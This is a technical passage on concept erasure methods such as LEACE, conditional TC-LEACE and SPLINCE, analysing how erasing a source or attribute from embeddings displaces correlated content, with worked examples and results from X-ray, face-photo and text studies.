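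The Supreme Court collections are less balanced. In the version of the Oyez and Wikipedia collection that Kiepura and colleagues rebuilt, 1,753 of the 3,297 documents have no linked partner. If Wikipedia's editors prefer to write about constitutional cases, such cases might be 20 percentage points more common among the unpaired Wikipedia summaries than among the unpaired Oyez ones. The difference across the whole collection would then be only about half as large, because the paired documents cover the same cases.

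Searching for an exact partner is also a weak test for the topic shift, because two summaries of the same case share names, laws and facts that distinguish them from thousands of other summaries. The partner stays nearest unless another case is close enough for the shift to move it ahead. Searches for any document on the same broad topic depend much less on such specific details, so the shift can change their results more easily.

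The clustering test comes closer to such a search, but its sample is also balanced. Kiepura and colleagues rebuilt the policy collection with at most 64 documents on each topic from each source. With 21 topics, this allows up to 1,344 documents per source, and they collected 1,301 bill summaries and 1,309 newspaper articles. These numbers almost exactly match those in the original study, which suggests that Fan and colleagues used the same limit.

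These totals limit how far the topic mixes can differ. Even if each source's shortfall were confined to one topic, and that topic differed between sources, the square of Cramér's V would be only about 0.013. The correlation between the source and any linear topic score would then be at most about 0.12, and erasure would remove at most 1.3% of the score's variance. The large purity gains for bills and newspapers therefore come from a collection in which erasure could remove little information about the topic labels. The sources may differ more within topics, since the newspaper articles come from the project's Pennsylvania collection and the bills from Congress.

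Executive orders are spread less evenly across topics. None of the 598 orders concerns culture, and Kiepura and colleagues do not list the counts for the other 20 topics. With at most 64 orders per topic, Cramér's V between orders and newspapers could range from about 0.12, if those 20 topics are equally common, to about 0.5, if nine of them reach the limit.

The gains were smaller in comparisons that included executive orders. Averaged over Fan and colleagues' ten models, purity rose by 0.15 for bills and newspapers, 0.08 for orders and newspapers, and 0.07 for bills and orders. The residual-topic formula predicts this pattern, but other differences could also produce it. There are fewer than half as many orders as bills or newspaper articles, and bills and orders may be similar in style, which would leave less for erasure to correct. Fan and colleagues suggest that the source signal may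 be less distinct for orders and newspapers.

Kiepura and colleagues say they did not investigate the correlation between source and content. Its effects could be studied in their collection of tweets and bill summaries, which has no limit on the number of documents per topic. The bills date from the Congresses that sat between 2007 and the start of 2017, and the tweets from June 2017 to January 2019, so issues that arose in between can appear only in the tweets. But these documents have no topic labels, so Kiepura and colleagues could measure only how well classifiers recover the source, not whether erasure moved tweets on immigration closer to bills on immigration or to bills on something else.

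## Measured losses when content and attribute are correlated

Fan and colleagues clustered and searched text collections with similar topic mixes across sources, so their results cannot show how much content is lost through erasure when topic and source are strongly correlated. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues measured this kind of loss, but in image classification rather than text similarity. They erased one attribute from embeddings of X-rays and photographs, then tested how well classifiers could still detect another. The study is the most direct measurement so far because it covers many real associations, some of them strong.

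### The offset between groups

In the chest X-rays, a collapsed lung corresponds to the topic and a chest tube to the source. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so the two often occur together. The association β is the rate of collapsed lungs in images with a tube minus the rate in images without one, and it equals 0.77.

Suppose a linear score has a content gap of d, meaning that among images with a tube and among images without one, it averages d points higher when the lung is collapsed. Because guardedness gives these two groups the same mean score, among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must average 0.77d lower than those without. This offset of −βd is the same shift that the residual topic produces.

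A document's dot product with a fixed query is also a linear score, so the offset applies to document search too. Suppose immigration is more common among tweets than bills, and an immigration query scores immigration documents d points above health documents within each source. After erasure, immigration tweets score on average only (1 − β)d above health bills, while immigration bills score (1 + β)d above health tweets.

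### Ranking errors by type of pair

To turn the offset into error rates, He and colleagues assume normally distributed scores with equal variance in every combination of content and attribute. They measure performance by the AUC, which here is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen image with a collapsed lung above a randomly chosen image without one.

Let Δ be the content gap divided by the standard deviation of the score within each combination. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so the AUC for two images from the same group is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For images from different groups, the offset changes the gap:

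- Pairs that follow the association (a collapsed lung with a tube against neither): AUC = Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)
- Reverse pairs (a collapsed lung without a tube against a tube without a collapsed lung): AUC = Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2)

The table gives the results for Δ = 2.

| β | Same group | Pairs that follow the association | Reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
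| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

Without the offset, every AUC would be 0.92. At β = 0.77, the score ranks pairs that follow the association only somewhat better than chance and reverse pairs almost perfectly. The gain does not make up for the loss, partly because reverse pairs are always less common. Of all pairs of one X-ray that shows a collapsed lung and one that does not, 39% follow the association and 0.6% are reverse pairs.

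### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues took embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and used LEACE to remove linear information about the tube. They then trained two detectors for a collapsed lung on the resulting embeddings, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and tested them on other patients. The table compares these detectors with ones trained on the original embeddings.

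| Detector and comparison | AUC before | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all pairs | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Linear, collapsed lung without a tube against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 |
| Linear, collapsed lung with a tube against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 |
| Neural network, all pairs | 0.918 | 0.897 |

The linear detector's AUC fell by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from pairs with one image from each group. Before erasure, the detector found treated collapsed lungs more easily than untreated ones. After erasure, it could barely distinguish treated collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

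Some of this loss is desirable, because the original detector evidently used the tube as a clue to the diagnosis, and erasure should remove such shortcuts. If treated and untreated collapsed lungs are equally visible, a detector that ignored the tube would have an AUC of about 0.886 for both. The fall from 0.949 to 0.886 would then account for only about a fifth of the cross-group loss, and the rest would make the detector worse than one that never used the tube.

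The other 27% of the loss came from images in the same group, which the offset does not affect. Added noise may be one cause. In the two-number example, if both numbers are noisy, the residual topic Z − ρC contains noise from both. The standard deviation of the noise is then √(1 + ρ²) times that in the original topic number, while the gap between topics within a source stays the same. For these X-rays ρ is 0.54, which would mean 14% more noise and a 12% smaller Δ. The fall from 0.886 to 0.808 corresponds to a 28% smaller Δ, so the added noise would explain less than half of it.

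The formula overestimated the cross-group loss, predicting 0.146 from the original embeddings when the measured loss was 0.128. He and colleagues attribute the error to guardedness holding only approximately for new patients. When they applied the formula to the same-group AUCs after erasure and added the remaining difference between the group means, the error fell to 0.002. Two other image models gave similar results, with total losses of 0.169 and 0.170, about two-thirds of which came from cross-group pairs.

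Erasure also hid the real association between tubes and collapsed lungs. A score equal to the diagnosis would rank images with a tube above images without one with an AUC of (1 + β)/2, or 0.886. The linear detector's score had an AUC of 0.909 before erasure and 0.569 afterwards, so anyone who used the erased score to compare how common collapsed lungs are in the two groups would find little difference. A researcher who compares the topics of tweets and bills after erasure has the same problem.

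### Face photographs

The X-rays provide only one value of β. To vary it, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They selected 85 pairs of attributes, erased one attribute in each pair and measured how well classifiers detected the other. The association between paired attributes ranged from almost zero, for smiling and bushy eyebrows, to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones. They repeated the test with four image models.

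They divided the pairs into thirds by the size of β, ignoring its sign. The average size was 0.013 in the weakest third, 0.063 in the middle third and 0.226 in the strongest. In the strongest third, the cross-group part of the linear detectors' loss was 0.031 to 0.039, depending on the model. The average over all 85 pairs was 0.011 to 0.014, so most of the cross-group loss came from the strongest third. Cross-group comparisons accounted for about four-fifths of the total loss in that third, but for less than half of the much smaller loss in the weakest third.

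In the balanced collection of bills and newspaper articles that Fan and colleagues clustered, no topic's share can differ between the two sources by more than about 3 percentage points. That limit corresponds to a β of about 0.03, near the boundary between the weakest and middle thirds of the face pairs, where erasure caused little loss. A β of 0.77 would be unusual for a single topic in a large text collection, because the topic would have to make up at least 77% of one source. But a topic can easily be 20 or 30 points more common in one source, and smaller differences in several topics can add up.

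He and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the loss before erasing anything. They calculated Δ from the same-group AUCs of the original embeddings and applied the formula. Across the 85 pairs, the predicted cross-group losses matched the measured ones with an R² of 0.92 to 0.96 and an average error of about 0.003. A regression on the size of β alone reached an R² of only 0.41 to 0.53. The loss also depends on how well the detector separates the content within each group and on how often a comparison crosses groups.

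Simulations also supported the formula. He and colleagues generated artificial embeddings with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and with different angles between the content and attribute directions. A version of the formula that uses the same-group AUCs after erasure had an average error of 0.003 and a maximum error of 0.011. Skewed or heavy-tailed noise made little difference. With far fewer samples per dimension, the formula overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, much as it had for the X-rays.

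A researcher could apply the same calculation to text similarity, using topic labels for a sample from each source and an estimate of how well the similarity score separates topics within a source. He and colleagues found that the formula works for trained linear detectors but strongly overestimates the loss for neural networks. They did not test it on cosine or dot-product scores, so its accuracy for these is unknown. Such scores will often separate topics less well than a detector trained to do so. At Δ = 1, the AUC is 0.76 for pairs from the same source, but only 0.56 for pairs that follow the association when β = 0.77.

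### The attribute among images with the same content

The offset should also make the erased attribute detectable among images with the same content. He et al. tested this by using a logistic regression on the embedding and the true diagnosis to identify the images with a tube. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, its AUC was 0.822 before LEACE and 0.606 afterwards.

LEACE therefore removed much of the linear difference between images with the same diagnosis, which would also help a similarity search. Sampling error explains some of the remaining difference. When He and colleagues included the test images in the sample used to fit LEACE, so that guardedness held exactly on that sample, the AUC fell to 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among images with one. In the face photographs, with embeddings from the image-text model CLIP, the average AUC after LEACE was 0.579 over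 all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third. This higher AUC for strongly associated pairs is consistent with the offset.

Mean subtraction did worse when He and colleagues tested it. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube from 0.877 to 0.944. The AUC also rose with the other two image models, by 0.066 and 0.142. EleutherAI had warned that mean subtraction can make an attribute easier for nonlinear models to detect, as happened here.

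### What a neural network can recover

LEACE lowered the neural network detector's AUC by only 0.021, about an eighth of the linear detector's loss. The contrast was larger for the face photographs, where the cross-group loss in the strongest third was 0.001 to 0.003 for neural networks, less than a tenth of the loss for linear detectors.

Most of the information about the content is therefore still in the erased embeddings, but erasure has shifted it. A linear detector applies the same weights and threshold to every image, so it cannot correct for an offset that depends on the tube. A neural network can, because the erased embeddings still contain nonlinear information about the tube. A classifier detected the tube with an AUC of 0.804 after LEACE, compared with 0.934 before.

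The neural network appears to make this correction, restoring most of the association between collapsed lungs and tubes that LEACE had hidden from linear methods. After LEACE, its score for a collapsed lung predicted whether an image showed a tube with an AUC of 0.880, close to the 0.886 that the true diagnosis would give. The linear detector's score reached only 0.569.

A fixed similarity measure cannot undo the displacement, because no training step adapts it to treat tweets and bills differently. A researcher with enough topic labels could train a neural network to undo it, but could also use the labels to classify the documents by topic directly. Researchers often use similarity because they lack such labels.

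The linear detector is a better guide to what happens to similarity, but it still has an advantage over cosine similarity. He and colleagues trained it on the erased embeddings, so it could use the directions that best separated the diagnoses, whereas a cosine also includes directions unrelated to the topic.

### Correlated and uncorrelated control attributes

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, introduced a nonlinear eraser and compared it with LEACE and other methods. Their tests on CelebA show how the damage to other attributes depends on their correlation with the erased one. They erased each of the 40 attributes in turn from CLIP embeddings, then measured how accurately classifiers detected the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For the attribute "male", the five most correlated are wearing lipstick (absolute correlation 0.80), heavy makeup,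 no beard, attractiveness and a five o'clock shadow.

The table shows the number of erased attributes, out of 40, for which average accuracy on the five controls fell by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. It includes Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026).

| Eraser | Control attributes | Within 1 point | Within 3 points | Within 5 points |
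|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Least correlated | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| LEACE | Most correlated | 20 | 37 | 40 |
| Obliviator | Least correlated | 15 | 29 | 39 |
| Obliviator | Most correlated | 2 | 15 | 30 |

LEACE lowered accuracy more on correlated attributes, as the residual-topic formula predicts, but the average loss never exceeded 5 points. The difference between the two sets of controls is also less clear than it appears from the counts. The test set had only 300 images, so a loss of 1 point means 15 additional errors in 1,500 predictions, which could easily be chance for any one attribute. Many of the least correlated controls are rare attributes, such as pale skin or a double chin. A classifier that always answers no is right about these nearly every time, so erasure can't lower accuracy much.

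The strength of the correlation also did not reliably predict which attributes would exceed the limits. Erasing "male" lowered accuracy on its five controls by no more than 1 point, despite its 0.80 correlation with lipstick. Erasing "pointy nose" lowered accuracy by more than 3 points, although its strongest correlation with any other attribute is 0.25. Chance may have contributed to these results, and so may the small fitting sample. Avitan and colleagues fitted the erasers on 1,200 images with 768-dimensional embeddings, so guardedness probably held only loosely on the test images. Trained classifiers may also have compensated for some of the displacement, as the neural network did on the X-rays.

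Avitan and colleagues also ran LEACE on text, using the internal states of 13 language models. When they erased gender from biographies, accuracy at identifying the person's profession rose by 0.2 points on average (−1.3 to +3.5 for individual models). They also erased the safety of a response and measured its helpfulness (+0.8 points), and erased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and measured answer preference (no change on average). LEACE removes only one of 896 or more dimensions in these models, which leaves a classifier plenty of other information for distinguishing many professions. These results are reassuring for anyone training a classifier on the erased embeddings, but they do not measure distances between biographies, and an offset along one direction could change how those distances rank.

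Obliviator did far more damage than LEACE, especially to correlated attributes. This fits the idea that LEACE displaces content more than it destroys it. Obliviator also removes nonlinear information about the erased attribute, which leaves a classifier less information for correcting the displacement. The Obliviator study found that the loss of useful information was more noticeable when the embedding model was fixed and the eraser had no labels for the content to keep. Both conditions usually hold when researchers erase the source before measuring document similarity.

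### Iterative projection

Before LEACE, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found a more severe form of this problem in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They studied iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a classifier for the attribute and removes the direction that the classifier uses. They started with a content classifier that did not use the attribute, because they had trained it only on examples with a single value of that attribute. Removing the attribute should have left the content classifier's accuracy unchanged.

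Kumar and colleagues varied κ, the share of examples in which the content label and the attribute label match. With balanced labels, κ equals the share of typical documents, (1 + ρ)/2, so κ = 0.5 means no correlation. In one test, the content label was whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". At every κ above 0.5, repeated projection reduced the content classifier to random guessing. In two tests on tweets, with the author's gender and race as the attributes, accuracy ended below 60%. In a test on artificial sentences, accuracy fell faster when κ was higher.

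Content is lost because the classifier trained to predict the attribute also uses the content. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the attribute's own features predict it perfectly. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the content also helps to separate those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. The projection then removes a mixture of content and attribute. The remaining content still predicts the attribute, so the next classifier uses it and the next projection removes more of it.

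Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the artificial sentences, the content was the presence of number words and the attribute was sentence length. At κ = 0.8, Kumar and colleagues examined the classifier at the point where its accuracy began to drop and found that changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. The projection had mixed length into the directions that the classifier used for number words.

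*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) similarly warns that, in models that combine images and text, iterative projection can lose more meaning as it removes more directions, and that orthogonal projection may remove useful components when the attribute and the task overlap. Holstege and colleagues, whose eraser addresses the loss of task information, cite Kumar and colleagues among the earlier work on that problem.

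The collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed does not predict the effect of LEACE. Accuracy fell even though the content classifier was retrained after each projection, because roughly 20 rounds of projection had removed the information itself. LEACE removes a single direction for two sources, and the X-ray results show that most of the content survives in some form. But the offset of −βd remains, because it follows from equal group means however many directions the eraser removes.

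## Erasers designed to keep the topic

LEACE hides the link between collapsed lungs and chest tubes because it gives images with and without a tube the same mean embedding, whatever the reason for the difference. An eraser could instead remove only the difference between images with and without a tube that share a diagnosis. For documents, that would mean removing what distinguishes a tweet on immigration from a bill on immigration, and keeping any difference that arises because tweets cover immigration more often.

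### Two reasons why sources differ

The law of total covariance separates these two kinds of difference. Let C be 1 for tweets and 0 for bills, and let q be the share of documents on immigration, with the rest on health. Let c₁ be the covariance between embedding and source among documents on immigration, and c₀ the same covariance among documents on health. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean embeddings of the two topics, and r₁ and r₀ the shares of tweets among the documents on each. Then, as He and colleagues write it,

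Cov(X, C) = [q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀] + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The bracketed part is the source signal among documents on the same topic. The last term comes from the topic. It points along the difference between the topic means and is zero if tweets make up the same share of both topics.

In the two-number example, where X = (Z, C) and both numbers are ±1, the within-topic part is (0, 1 − ρ²) and the part that runs through the topic is (ρ, ρ²). At ρ = 0.8 these are (0, 0.36) and (0.8, 0.64), so the second is almost three times as long as the first. LEACE sends the direction of their sum to zero.

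### Equal means overall or within each topic

The same split applies to erased embeddings, marked here with a prime. Guardedness makes the left-hand side zero, so the two parts must cancel:

q c₁′ + (1 − q) c₀′ = −q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(μ₁′ − μ₀′)

If topic and source are associated and the topic means still differ after erasure, the right-hand side is not zero, so tweets and bills must still differ within at least one topic. In the two-number example at ρ = 0.8, the number that LEACE leaves has a covariance of −0.288 with the source within topics, which cancels the covariance of +0.288 through the topic.

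A linear score on guarded embeddings cannot both separate the topics on average and give tweets and bills equal means within each topic (He et al., Proposition 1). This conflict is the source of the offset derived earlier.

A second part of the proposition covers perfect nonlinear erasure, which makes the embedding statistically independent of the source. When topic and source are associated, any score computed from such an embedding either carries no information about the topic or is related to the source within topics. A more powerful eraser therefore involves the same trade-off as LEACE.

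The right choice depends on why the researcher wants to remove the source. Overall guardedness suits someone who has to hide the source. For example, a company that wants to keep gender out of a model that screens job applications may not want the average score to differ between men and women, even if the difference comes from their professions. Conditional erasure would leave that difference in place. At ρ = 0.8, anyone who can read the topic from an embedding can correctly guess its source 90% of the time.

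Conditional erasure suits someone who wants documents on the same topic to match. Researchers who pool collections to cluster or search them usually want this, and they don't need to correct for the link between topic and source, because it is a fact about the collections. He et al. make a similar argument about privacy. If a hospital shares embeddings so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs, the recipients will learn the diagnosis anyway and can infer from it that the patient is likely to have a chest tube. Blocking that inference lowers accuracy and protects nothing beyond what the hospital has already agreed to reveal.

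### Balanced and reweighted samples

The simplest remedy is to fit LEACE on a different sample of documents. If tweets make up the same share of every topic in that sample, the part of the covariance due to topic is zero, and LEACE removes only the within-topic part. In the two-number example, it then returns (Z, 0), as in the earlier case with ρ = 0, regardless of the correlation in the full collection.

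To build a sample with equal numbers from every combination of topic and source, the researcher needs topic labels for some documents from each source. This wastes labels when some combinations are rare. At ρ = 0.8, atypical documents make up 10% of a random sample, so a balanced subset can contain at most 20% of that sample.

Weighting uses all the labelled documents. Each document's weight is the share its combination of topic and source would have if the two were independent, divided by the share that combination actually has. In the two-number example, the weight is 1/(1 + ρ) for typical documents and 1/(1 − ρ) for atypical ones, or 0.56 and 5 at ρ = 0.8. Every mean and covariance in the LEACE formula uses these weights. The estimates are less precise because a few documents have large weights. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted sample is equivalent to a balanced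 sample 1 − ρ² times as large, which is 36% here.

If a topic appears in only one source, no weighting can balance it, and it has no within-topic difference between sources to estimate. The eraser then depends on the differences estimated from the other topics.

### Conditional erasure

He and colleagues change the target directly with task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which uses the LEACE formula with c₀ and c₁ in place of Cov(X, C). It sends both to zero, so tweets and bills have equal means within each topic of the fitting sample. It changes the embeddings the least of all affine maps that do this. With two topics and two sources, it removes at most two directions. Fitting requires documents labeled with both topic and source, but the result is a single map that needs neither label for new documents.

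In the two-number example, c₀ and c₁ both point along (0, 1). The LEACE regression now estimates C − ρZ, the part of the source that the topic does not predict. Subtracting this from the second number leaves ρZ, so the erased embedding is

PX = (Z, ρZ)

Unlike ordinary LEACE, conditional erasure keeps the whole topic, along with the part of the source that the topic predicts. At ρ = 0.8, it places every document on immigration at (1, 0.8) and every document on health at (−1, −0.8), regardless of source.

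Even with noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each number, a classifier that uses the sign of the first number gets the topic wrong in only about 0.04% of documents at every ρ. After ordinary LEACE, the error reached 27% at ρ = 0.8.

Conditional erasure also permits comparisons between sources. The first number averages ρ among tweets and −ρ among bills, which correctly reflects how much more often tweets concern immigration. For any embeddings, He and colleagues show that the remaining covariance with the source is

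Cov(X′, C) = (r₁ − r₀) Cov(X′, Z)

with Z coded as 1 for immigration and 0 for health. This is exactly the covariance that would remain if the embedding revealed nothing about the source except through the topic.

Balanced fitting and conditional erasure can give different results when the source affects topics differently. In the earlier example, tweets scored half a point above bills for health and half a point below them for immigration. These differences cancel in a balanced sample, so LEACE does not remove them. TC-LEACE removes each one separately.

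Removing source information separately for each topic takes more directions and more labelled data as the number of topics grows. With two sources, extending TC-LEACE to the 21 policy topics that Fan's team used could remove up to 21 directions, one per topic. The study by He and colleagues, which covered only binary labels, required at least 50 images for every combination of content and attribute. The same rule would require at least 2,100 labelled policy documents. A less demanding version gives ordinary LEACE a modified source label, equal to C minus the share of documents on the same topic that are tweets. This label's covariance with the embedding is the average of the within-topic covariances, so the eraser removes a single direction. Opposite source differences in two topics can cancel in that average and survive, as they do with balanced fitting.

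None of these methods protects content that the labels leave out. If tweets are more critical than bills on every topic, an eraser that conditions only on topic will remove that difference in tone along with the source.

### Documents paired across sources

Pairs of documents with the same content can replace topic labels. If every tweet in the fitting sample had a matching bill summary, source would be uncorrelated with topic and with any other content the pairs share. Fitting LEACE only on these pairs would work like fitting it on a balanced sample, without requiring topic definitions. It would also protect distinctions that broad labels miss, such as the one between border security and work visas.

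Several of the collections that Fan and colleagues used contain suitable pairs. They fitted their eraser for Supreme Court summaries on 780 pairs from Oyez and Wikipedia plus 1,762 unpaired summaries, which may cover different kinds of cases. Fitting it on the pairs alone would remove that possible source of bias but leave a smaller sample. Their 444 pairs of news articles came with no unpaired documents, so the eraser for that collection was already fitted only on pairs.

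Paired descriptions have weaknesses too. Cases that both Oyez and Wikipedia describe may be better known than the rest, and the style difference may not be the same for obscure cases. The two descriptions of a case may also differ in content. If Wikipedia regularly discusses a ruling's later effects and Oyez does not, the eraser will remove that information along with the style.

### Keeping the covariance with the topic

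SPLINCE, the eraser of Holstege and colleagues, keeps overall guardedness and adds a constraint to protect the topic:

PΣ_XC = 0 and PΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ

SPLINCE changes the embeddings least on average among the maps P that remove their covariance with the source and keep their covariance with the topic. Like LEACE, it whitens the embeddings, projects them and undoes the whitening. Both projections have the same kernel, but LEACE's is orthogonal in the whitened coordinates, while the range of SPLINCE's contains the directions in which the embeddings covary with the topic. The two methods give the same map if the topic and source covariances are perpendicular after whitening. No solution exists if the two covariances are parallel, because P would have to send the same direction to zero and leave it unchanged.

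In the two-number example, Σ_XC = (ρ, 1) and Σ_XZ = (1, ρ). The only matrix that satisfies both constraints gives

PX = (1, ρ) · (Z − ρC) / (1 − ρ²)

The erased embedding keeps exactly its original covariance with the topic. But the residual topic, Z − ρC, still determines each document's position along a line, now in a new direction and at a larger scale. At ρ = 0.8, every distance between documents is 3.6 times as long as after LEACE, so the distances rank in the same order.

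The table gives distances from an immigration tweet at ρ = 0.8, and the mean squared change that each eraser makes to the embeddings.

| Eraser | Erased embedding | To an immigration bill | To a health tweet | To a health bill | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (Z, C) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| LEACE | (Z − ρC, 0) | 1.60 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.64 |
| LEACE, balanced fit | (Z, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
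| TC-LEACE | (Z, ρZ) | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| SPLINCE | (1, ρ)(Z − ρC)/(1 − ρ²) | 5.69 | 7.11 | 1.42 | 4.56 |

SPLINCE leaves the immigration tweet closer to the health bill than to the immigration bill, as LEACE does. It restores the average difference between topics by stretching the erased embeddings, which also widens the gap between sources within each topic. The stretch grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

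The stretch can change rankings when the embedding contains other content. Suppose the earlier example has tone (±1) as a third number. After LEACE, a critical immigration tweet is 1.6 from a critical immigration bill and 2 from a supportive immigration tweet, so the bill is closer. After SPLINCE, the distance to the bill is 5.69 and the distance to the supportive tweet is still 2, so the tweet is closer. Giving the topic direction more weight therefore moves documents on the same topic but from different sources further apart.

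As He and colleagues point out, SPLINCE cannot escape Proposition 1, because it guarantees both guardedness and a linear topic signal.

### Conditional erasure on X-rays and photographs

On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear detector's loss by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042. As He and colleagues expected, most of the gain came in comparisons between images with and without a tube, where the loss fell from 0.128 to 0.023. The AUC for separating images of treated collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube was 0.887 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.614 after LEACE. With two other image models, the total loss fell by about three quarters.

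Some of this gain might come from the detector using the tube as a clue again. But the tube cannot help the detector tell apart images without one, and the AUC for those images was still higher after TC-LEACE (0.854) than after LEACE (0.808), so at least part of the gain has another source.

TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE did among images with the same diagnosis. Given the diagnosis, the best classifiers detected it with an AUC of 0.767 after TC-LEACE and 0.771 after LEACE. Linear classifiers did slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.624 versus 0.606), but only among images without a collapsed lung. The fitting samples contained only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues included the test images in the fitting sample, the AUC of linear classifiers fell to 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses,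 where guessing gives 0.5.

Testing erasure without accounting for the diagnosis gives a misleading result. Over all images, classifiers detected the tube with an AUC of 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE, which makes TC-LEACE look worse at erasure. The AUC is higher after TC-LEACE because it keeps the real association between tubes and collapsed lungs. Similarly, a classifier that still identifies the source of pooled documents after conditional erasure may be using only the sources' different mixes of topics, so the researcher has to test it within topics.

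In the face photographs, conditional erasure helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the cross-group loss in the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association. It made almost no difference in the middle third and slightly increased the loss in the weakest third, by 0.0003 to 0.0009. This increase probably arises because TC-LEACE can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Across all 85 pairs, the average improvement was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

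All these figures come from detectors trained on the erased embeddings, so they do not directly measure distances or cosines. But a fixed similarity measure cannot adapt to an offset as a trained detector can, so it should benefit at least as much from the offset's removal.

### Tests of SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on two text collections in which they could set how strongly the attribute to erase was associated with the content to keep. One was the set of biographies in which being male goes with being a professor. The other contained user comments in English, German and French, with language as the attribute to erase and toxicity as the content to keep. At the strongest setting, 90% of the English comments were toxic, compared with 10% of the others. In the test comments, language and toxicity were not associated.

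With a logistic regression refitted after each erasure and penalised for large coefficients, SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than LEACE and orthogonal projection on both collections as the association grew. This held both overall and for the combination of content and attribute with the lowest accuracy. The result depends on the penalty, since unpenalised models would make identical predictions. A likely explanation is that LEACE leaves the topic signal so small that a model needs large coefficients to use it, while SPLINCE restores its size. Without refitting, SPLINCE and LEACE had the same accuracy, 81.1%, on the full set of biographies, which covers 28 professions and has weaker associations.

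A second experiment used language models whose last layer stays fixed, which makes the setup more like a fixed similarity measure. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber", and a factual gender score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to erase the stereotype and keep the factual gender information. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" rose when the factual score increased by one.

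| Model | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE and SPLINCE removed the effect of the stereotype almost equally well. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for the stereotype score, where 1 means no effect, fell from 3.98 to 0.88 after LEACE and 0.82 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE retained more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model, but in both Llama 2 models it raised that effect well above its original size. An eraser can therefore keep the covariance with a label and still change the model's behaviour. This may be because SPLINCE meets its constraint by stretching, as in the two-number example.

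Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort embeddings because it enforces the covariance constraint even when that requires a larger change. When they applied it to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual effect rose to 78.17. In a test of identifying which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE did best for two of the three models, but performance fell as they applied it to more layers. They also say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

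Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, later found no benefit from using SPLINCE instead of LEACE on one image collection and three text collections. SPLINCE had the same worst-group accuracy as LEACE on three of them and was half a point lower on the fourth. Their own method adds a step before erasure that trains a transformation of the embeddings, so that erasing the attribute does less harm to predictions of the content. This step requires labels for both the attribute and the content. Across seven erasers and the four collections, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points.

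This large gain may not carry over to document similarity. Pont and Garth measured only classification. Applying LEACE after the transformation also still produces guarded embeddings, so by Proposition 1 there must still be an offset on the fitting data.

### Working without topic labels

A researcher who clusters documents to find their topics may not have topic labels, since the study is supposed to produce them. Fan and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It requires only the source of each document, which is usually on record.

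The eraser needs labels only for its fitting sample, so the objection is weaker than it seems. A few hundred or a few thousand labelled documents can be enough for a collection of any size, and paired documents need no labels. The labels also don't have to be the study's final categories, as long as they capture the main differences in what the sources cover.

Accuracy matters more than the number of categories might suggest. Suppose that in the two-number example some topic labels are wrong, and that errors are equally likely in tweets and bills. Let a be the correlation between the label and the true topic. Conditional erasure then places documents at positions proportional to Z − kC, where

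k = ρ(1 − a²) / (1 − ρ²a²)

With perfect labels, k is 0 and documents on the same topic coincide. With random labels, k equals ρ and the distances have the same order as under LEACE. At ρ = 0.8, labels that are right 95% of the time reduce k to 0.32. At 90% accuracy, k is 0.49, and an immigration tweet is only just closer to an immigration bill than to a health bill. At 80% accuracy, k is 0.67, and the health bill is closer. Broad but accurate labels have a similar weakness, because the eraser treats any difference in subtopics as part of the source.

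Clusters are a poor substitute for labels because an eraser can't learn the source signal from a cluster that contains only tweets and no bills to compare them with.

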